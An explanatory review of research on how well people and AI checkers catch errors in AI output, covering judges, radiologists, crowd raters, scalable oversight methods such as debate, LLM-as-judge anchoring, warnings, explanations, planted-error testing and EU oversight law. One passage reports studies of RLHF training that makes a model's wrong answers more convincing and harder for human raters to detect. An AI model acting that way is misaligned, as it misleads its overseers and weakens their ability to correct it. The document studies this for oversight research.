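One judge said that a law clerk had finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. The clerk had already done the research and so was well placed to notice, but someone who had started from the AI's memo would have had nothing to compare it with.

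### An experiment with a flawed draft

None of these studies gave sitting judges an AI draft with known errors and counted how many of the errors they corrected. The frequent overrides of risk scores in bail cases don't show that judges would be equally sceptical of a well-written draft. A judge who disagrees with a risk score still has the case file and can reach a decision without the score. A draft ruling presents facts already selected and arranged into an argument, so a judge who reads it first may never form an independent view.

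An experiment could give judges a case file and a draft ruling, with some drafts correct and others containing errors like those in the withdrawn orders. Some drafts should also leave out an important fact, because checking citations can't reveal what is missing. Researchers could tell half the judges that a law clerk wrote the draft and the other half that an AI did, to test whether judges check an AI's work less carefully, as the Greek experiment tried to do with teachers. Another group could decide the case before seeing any draft, so that researchers could count negative consultations, in which a judge changes a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the draft.

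## Evaluators who know less than the model, and AI models as checkers

A judge who reviews a flawed draft ruling can look for the right answer in the case file and the law. Companies that develop AI models often need judgments from people who can't check answers this way. They train their models partly on people's ratings, so if raters prefer convincing wrong answers to correct ones, training makes the model give more convincing wrong answers. The problem grows as models become more expert in fields such as surgery or contract law than the people who rate them.

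Scalable oversight is research into methods that would let people reliably judge models that know more than they do. In one method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

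An early success came in 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with the help of an AI chatbot. Together they did better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited strategies such as cross-examining the model, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found reason to doubt this explanation.

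On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. If questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

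The evidence for this is indirect. People probably ask the model more about harder questions, and they would get more of those wrong even if asking helped. The pattern did not appear in a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. People using the model still did better on that task than the model alone.

If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit will shrink as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions. The model gets 9 of those 30 wrong and 21 of the other 70, so it scores 70 by itself. If the person answers the 30 they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 79. Now suppose a newer model gets all of those 30 right and only 10 of the other 70 wrong. The model and the person using it both score 90. The person is doing the same thing as before, but their detection rate has fallen from 30% (9 of 30 errors)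 to zero (0 of 10).

### Two experiments with a model that was usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

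In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each guessed the answers to four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports that participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

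Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong. They answered 72 of these questions correctly, a detection rate of 37.5%, compared with about 50% expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may just have followed it. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's answers or worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways. They would have fewer such clues if the model's mistakes were consistent.

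Half of the participants first read arguments that an AI model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could consult other sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. Another ten people, recruited separately, did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers.

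| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer | 74% |
| People who saw its answer and its list of points to check | 73% |
| Ten people without AI | 73% |

At 20 minutes a question, each participant did about 16 hours of research, and would have scored slightly higher by accepting every AI answer. The lists may have failed because their suggestions were poor. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Two of the ten people without AI scored higher than all 106 participants who had it, but two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answers lowered anyone's score.

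The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

Participants had good reason to lean towards a model that was usually right, as radiologists do with an accurate tool, but not to become more confident in its wrong answers after checking them. If people weigh what they find properly, checking a wrong answer should, on average, lower their confidence in it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed one. However, only 12 of GPT-4's answers were wrong, so misleading web pages about a few of them could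 explain part of the rise in confidence.

### Two advisers instead of one

Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on people without expert knowledge, and their results are weak evidence about a full debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew about. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy did not clearly change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

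The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Going by the percentages, only about 92 people judged the debates in this comparison, and their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The single adviser also had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it was no better than guessing. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, deferring to the model would have scored 75%. The researchers knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with one leading model arguing for the answer it preferred.

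A wider gap in ability makes oversight harder still. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger. Another approach is to split a hard task into parts that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this assumes people can judge each part correctly, but in research, experts may disagree even about how much weight one experiment deserves.

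*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to spot. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious flaws in the training. In the reading task, for example, the model usually saw too little of the story to work out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues fixed this and other problems and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They still consider the general danger real, though, and they repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not rerun the tests on people.

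### AI models given the judges' cases

If people can't check a model's answers, another AI model might be able to. Some models resist influences that sway judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A driver had injured his passenger, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which capped her damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would allow the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

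Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Half the versions of the case used a flexible standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, but the researchers counted only one state as correct. Some older models followed the law slightly less often than the judges did.

An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a war crimes appeal to test how sympathy for the defendant affects rulings. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or mocked the court. When he was sympathetic but precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while judges upheld it about 40% of the time. The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. The 40% is a rough figure because only 31 judges took part, across four versions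 of the case.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the German dice experiment on Jev, an AI model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. The researchers gave Jev the sum of two dice before describing a shoplifting case. Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months after a three and 6.55 months after a nine, a difference of 0.30 months. Among the German lawyers, the difference was 2.53 months.

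The comparison makes Jev look better than it should, because the lawyers had to write the number down as the prosecutor's demand, while Jev only read it in passing. Jev also had to choose from a scale of three to nine months, which left less room for extreme sentences.

Framing changed Jev's choices less than people's. In a classic problem, 72% of people choose a certain outcome over a gamble when the wording describes gains, but only 22% do when it describes losses. Jev chose the certain outcome 100% of the time with the gains wording and 97% with the losses wording. However, switching from gains to losses raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points, which would matter to any software that used the probabilities. In a reworded version, the same switch lowered that probability by 11 points.

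Rewording also exposed a bigger weakness. Jev answered a famous probability question correctly all 500 times it was asked, but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. A model may do well on the tests that psychologists use on people partly because the tests are famous.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of evidence. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used six real criminal cases from Poland, which lawyers, judges and lay people had rated in an earlier study. The facts stayed the same, but either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came last. The average ratings of guilt, from 1 to 10, were:

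| Who rated the case | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

When raters also had to give a provisional rating halfway through, the differences grew to 1.77 for people, 1.80 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. A checker that records an early verdict may therefore give more weight to whatever it reads last.

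Medical questions produced much larger effects. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of ten models on 400 four-option exam questions. A prominent but misleading fact, which the researchers call an anchor, reduced average accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4% on text-only questions. On questions with images, it reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 19.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A confident, expert-sounding statement had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 63.7% on text-only questions and 14.6% on those with images. The study didn't compare the models with doctors, so it can't show whether doctors would have been misled less.

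### When an AI checker sees an earlier verdict

Developers already use AI models to score the output of other models, often in several rounds. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score from an earlier round affects the next one. In about 192,000 evaluations, eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, a note called the text a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

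Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores the most, by 0.71 points, which cut the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.41 points.

It is less clear that the models were anchoring on the number. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, its scores fell by about the same amount whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the model may have reacted to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. On another text, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. The models also could not know that the score was random, and a real failing score might be evidence of the text's quality.

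Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 real messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules, and treated those labels as the correct answers. An older AI model had labelled 219 of the messages correctly. When GPT-4.1 reviewed these 219 without seeing a previous label, it got 167 right. When the researchers showed it a wrong label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases (10%), the machine equivalent of negative consultations.

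A developer can avoid this more easily with software than with people, by leaving the earlier verdict out of the checker's input. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the verdict was less reliable. It prevented the loss of accuracy on the company's messages but did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it.

Even without an earlier verdict, AI checkers miss many errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their answers. Debate, which helped people, does not reliably help AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

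A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. The older AI model had mislabelled the other 222 of the company's messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 11% of these when it saw the old label and 22% when it didn't. Even without seeing the old label, it chose the same wrong one for 66% of the messages.

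## Warnings, explanations and other attempts to make reviewers catch more errors

An AI checker that repeats the first model's mistakes can't replace a careful person, so researchers have also looked for ways to make people more careful. The easiest would be to trust reviewers to notice when a machine is influencing them and correct for it.

### Whether people notice the influence

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took 47 estate agents and 54 students to see a house. They gave everyone its details, recent sales nearby and one of four list prices. The agents' average valuation was $114,204 with a list price of $119,900 and $128,754 with a list price of $149,900 (Lin, 2015, *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*). The valuation rose by $14,550, or 49% of the $30,000 difference in list price. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*,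 reports an anchoring index of 67% for agents.

According to Requarth, most of the agents denied that the seller's price had influenced them and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Some may have noticed the influence but denied it, because admitting that they had copied the seller's price would mean admitting that they hadn't done their job. A hospital that asked radiologists whether an AI had swayed them would likewise be unable to distinguish those who hadn't noticed its influence from those who didn't want to admit it.

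Requarth also cites a study of AI literacy and one of biased writing suggestions, but neither tested experts. In the literacy study, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic questions from the law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants with higher AI literacy scores were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The paper's second study, in which 452 people could earn money for judging themselves accurately, had similar results.

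The study by Fernandes and colleagues supports a weaker claim than Requarth's conclusion that knowledge of AI makes people worse at detecting its influence. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own understanding in a questionnaire, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that such ratings don't match the results of objective tests. People who overrate themselves on a questionnaire may also overestimate their test scores, whatever they know about AI.

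Training may improve how people use AI without improving how well they judge themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students used an AI model in a science task, but their self-ratings hardly changed and did not predict how they used the model. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, feedback on participants' own thinking led them to hand less of the work to an AI assistant, but did not significantly change how accurately they predicted their own test scores.

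### Warnings

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) tested whether a warning helps people who don't notice the AI's influence by themselves. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote short essays on disputed subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered phrases that favoured one side. In the first experiment, the opinions of people who were offered these phrases ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without the AI. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the phrases.

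In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes, and most participants denied that the AI had influenced them. The messages resembled those in real AI products, according to the paper, as quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their participants, who were students or people recruited online, pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They had to say whether each picture of a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested answers for 60 pictures and was wrong about 10, all with the same 60/40 split of colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. The table gives the share of errors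 on pictures with that split:

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
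| 3 (243 people online) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing about the AI's accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. This was the only clear difference between groups. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, which would be a framing effect, but the two groups that read these statements did not differ significantly.

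The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment but not clearly in the third, which used the same wording. When the two are combined, the estimated reduction in errors while the AI was on is about 9 percentage points, and a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 16 points. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as those who had no AI.

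The warnings did not seem to make people reject more of the AI's correct answers. That is encouraging, but the task was very easy. Anyone who looked properly could see which colour was more common, so participants who doubted the AI could check its answer and keep it if it was right. A radiologist looking at a faint patch can't check the AI's answer so easily, and a general warning might lead them to reject more correct answers as well as fix more errors.

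The ease of checking probably also explains much of the difference from the writing experiments. Writers had no correct opinion on the death penalty to check a suggestion against, and the researchers measured whether opinions changed, not whether writers accepted a wrong answer. A writer could obey the warning by rejecting every suggested phrase and still change their opinion. The wording of the warnings is a less likely explanation, because the warning that worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment was also very general.

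Their participants also had some insight into how much they relied on the AI, as those who made more of its errors tended to report following it more (correlations of 0.49 to 0.58 across the three experiments). The students who read nothing about accuracy estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they made the most errors because they still followed it on pictures where it was wrong.

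A warning about particular answers might therefore work better. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the writing study, told Dolan that warnings may need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. The accuracy ratings that raised doctors' scores in the second ChatGPT trial were a warning of this kind, and the JudgeGPT course steered judges away from one specific type of question.

### Explanations in words

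An explanation could help reviewers by giving them something to check, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and chose between five drugs by dividing 100 points among them. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and could change their answers. Half of the students also saw an explanation of the advice.

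The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. In 1,000 cases, that would add about 46 correct answers and remove about 13. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that wants the best average accuracy could reasonably provide them, even though they made the students worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

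Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers treat a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. The researchers calculated from how far the students changed their answers that they treated the explained advice as if it were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Its true accuracy was 73%.

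Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 with the probabilities. The researchers suggest the explanations resolved the doubt the probabilities had raised.

They also report that explanations of wrong advice did the most damage, 12.4 points, among "humble experts", students who scored well but were suitably unsure of themselves. Because the participants were students, the result doesn't show how experienced doctors would respond.

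### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which heatmaps seemed to protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with both the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category.

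When radiologists saw the AI's altered suggestion before making their own judgment, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 32 of 180 with them. The least experienced group, which had only two radiologists, followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) without heatmaps and 12 of 60 (20.0%) with them. The overall reduction was smaller after statistical adjustment (an odds ratio of 0.56, compared with 0.38 from the raw counts).

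The radiologists always got the heatmaps in the last round, when they were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. By then they had spent a round with an AI that was often wrong, and may have learned to distrust it. The experiment can't separate these influences from the effect of the heatmaps. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* also reports a benefit, but its experiment included only four radiologists.

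The two kinds of explanation also work differently. GPT-4o gave reasons for its answer, and a student who didn't know which drug was right had little way to check them. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then judge that part of the image directly. The type of error may also matter. Pesapane and colleagues altered the AI's category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would still have reflected what the AI originally found, and the mismatch could have alerted the radiologists to the error. When an AI makes a mistake by itself, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and might support the mistake.

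The evidence that written reasons can harm is stronger than the evidence that heatmaps help, because Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned far more people to their conditions. Neither result settles whether explanations help or harm in other tasks. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Heatmaps are also unlikely to help with a cancer that the AI has missed, since they may not highlight it. In the eye-tracking study described by AuntMinnie, the researchers advise manufacturers to make such misses as rare as possible, because radiologists may dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more prompts, which were associated with longer reading times.

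### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice makes any conflict between the two easier to notice. In the most direct test, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, judging first made them less susceptible to misleading advice. The mammogram study found little difference. Radiologists gave in to a wrong suggestion in 36.1% of readings when they saw it first (65 of 180), and in 33.9% when they saw it after an initial reading (61 of 180).

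Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of judging first. The 65 readings counted when the AI's suggestion came first could include mistakes that the radiologist would have made anyway, whereas when it came second, the researchers counted only cases where the radiologist had been right and then changed to the AI's wrong category. Pesapane and colleagues still suggest that a safer routine may require an unaided first reading, although their figures give that idea little support.

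Other experiments confirm that AI can mislead people even when they record their own judgment first. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people said whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The medical students also recorded their answers first, and explanations of wrong advice still misled them. Everyone in both experiments judged first, so neither shows whether people would have done even worse without that step.

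Judging first is slow because the reviewer has to do the whole task. Suppose a radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan alone and one minute to check an AI's reading. Judging first would take five minutes per scan, which is longer than working without the AI. Requiring it for a random tenth of scans would raise the average from one minute to only 1.4 minutes. That would protect few patients directly, but it would let the hospital count negative consultations.

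Reviewers also have to make a real first judgment. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "no bleed" on every scan and wait for the AI. A radiologist who takes the first judgment seriously may become attached to it and make more false overrides. The dermatologists who answered before seeing CORA's advice lost more by keeping wrong answers than by giving up right ones.

### Arguing the opposite case

If an anchor works by bringing to mind facts that support it, deliberately looking for facts against it should weaken its effect. For example, a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate of "90% probability of a bleed" would ask what else could explain the bright patch, and what they would expect to see if the AI were wrong.

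Some of the best support comes from negotiation experiments by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler, which Lin describes. The effect of a first offer disappeared when negotiators thought about the other side's limits or alternatives. A house buyer, for example, would work out the lowest price the seller would accept. This gives the buyer a specific figure to aim for, which a reviewer who only asks "could this be wrong?" doesn't have.

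The prosecutor's number influenced the German defence lawyers even though they were arguing the other side, and offering a rival number may not help either. In their post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski and Wistrich write that such counter-anchors are ineffective because people tend to focus on one of the available numbers. They see more promise in reasonable anchors, citing work by Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna, and they tried to supply some with their own list of comparable awards.

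An AI can write the opposing case for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. This helped people in the debates run by Carro and colleagues but made no clear difference in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

The exercise takes less time than a full first judgment but has to be repeated for every output, including the correct ones. If an AI is wrong about 2% of scans and each exercise takes 30 seconds, a radiologist spends 25 minutes on the exercise for every error it could reveal. A reviewer who looks for objections and finds none may also become more confident in a wrong answer, as the freelancers did after researching GPT-4's answers online.

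*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* tested a more general pause for reflection. Students who used ChatGPT with a reflection step had an attribution-bias score of 0.21, compared with 0.42 for students who used it freely, which means they were less self-serving in how they explained their right and wrong answers. This might help them learn from mistakes, but it doesn't show that they caught more of them.

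### Planting known errors

A hospital could estimate how often its radiologists catch AI errors by mixing old scans with confirmed diagnoses into their regular work and attaching a wrong AI reading to some of the scans. Old scans with correct AI readings would show how often the same radiologists override the AI when it is right.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, since they would know that some outputs were wrong and that someone was tracking how many they caught. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards, but add that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it.

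Experiments have shown that planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues used them to measure how much more often inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions than experienced ones did, and Pesapane and colleagues used them to compare readings with and without heatmaps. But both teams planted errors outside routine care, to measure radiologists' performance rather than improve it, so their results can't show that planting errors in a hospital would help radiologists catch more real ones.

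Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes more planted errors than these experiments used. A radiologist who corrects 6 of 12 has an estimated rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A hospital that planted one error in every 100 scans would need 10,000 scans per radiologist to reach 100 errors. Reading time would rise by only about 1%, plus the time spent on any correct test scans, but the result could take a year or more. Pooling results across a department would be much faster.

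Planting errors more often would speed up the measurement but could change how reviewers behave. Radiologists in the breast screening comparison were more inclined to suspect cancer when half the images showed it. Frequent planted errors could likewise make reviewers more inclined to object without making them better at telling good output from bad.

Planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real errors, which may occur in harder cases, as CORA's did. A radiologist who notices when someone has changed a mammogram's category by one step could still miss most of the AI's real errors.

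Planting errors is hardest where the work has no agreed answer or where a missed error takes effect at once. Software can withdraw a planted scan as soon as the radiologist signs it off, because no patient is waiting for the result. If a court planted a false quotation in a draft ruling for a real case, the judge might sign it. The court would therefore have to use invented cases, which the judge might recognise as a test.

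## Laws that rely on a human reviewer, and when review lowers the error rate

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include tools for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The oversight rules don't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. They also don't require planted-error tests, such as a hospital adding errors to its scans to see whether its radiologists catch them.

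### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

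The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

A provider could meet the awareness requirement without helping reviewers catch more errors. General warnings about AI mistakes reduced errors in some experiments but not in others. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan.

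The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The second check adds less if both people start from the AI's match, as with two doctors who have both seen an AI's output.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool introduced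 in early 2027 without meeting Article 14.

The amendment also weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

### Credit scores that lenders rely on

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

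An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, but only if the review is real. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but not how it had weighted her data, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because only the agency knew how it was calculated.

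The judgment doesn't put a figure on "strongly". A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. That suggests they relied heavily on the score, but staff might have refused many of the same people without it, just as the Wisconsin bail judge agreed with most of a tool's recommendations without seeing them. A bank could measure its reliance by withholding the score from staff for a random share of applications.

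Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most significant automated decisions with safeguards, Rijo reports. The European Commission has proposed changes to the EU version. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights network. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

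### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a judge's use of a risk score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge cited the tool, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime in ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

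The court let the sentence stand but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

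- the company keeps the formula secret
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and updating

According to Rijo, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure they actually applied, and must take any claim of trade secrecy to an authority or court instead of using it to refuse an answer.

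Requiring judges to give independent reasons is a weak safeguard against anchoring. A judge can find good reasons for a sentence that a score has influenced, and in the secretary's case an irrelevant award influenced judges just as much when they had to give reasons. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, since the other reasons were substantial, but most of the junior lawyers who rolled dice also said the number they rolled had made no difference.

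### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025).

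His second criticism is that if reviewers can't do the job, requiring them can legitimise a flawed system. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an unreliable fraud-detection tool, and critics object. The agency replies that an official will make every final decision, so the objection loses force and the tool goes into use. The official then approves nearly everything the tool recommends. When the errors come to light, the agency and the tool's vendor can both blame the official. Without the promise of review, the agency might have had to fix the tool or abandon it.

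Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. Agencies could still use human reviewers where evidence supports doing so.

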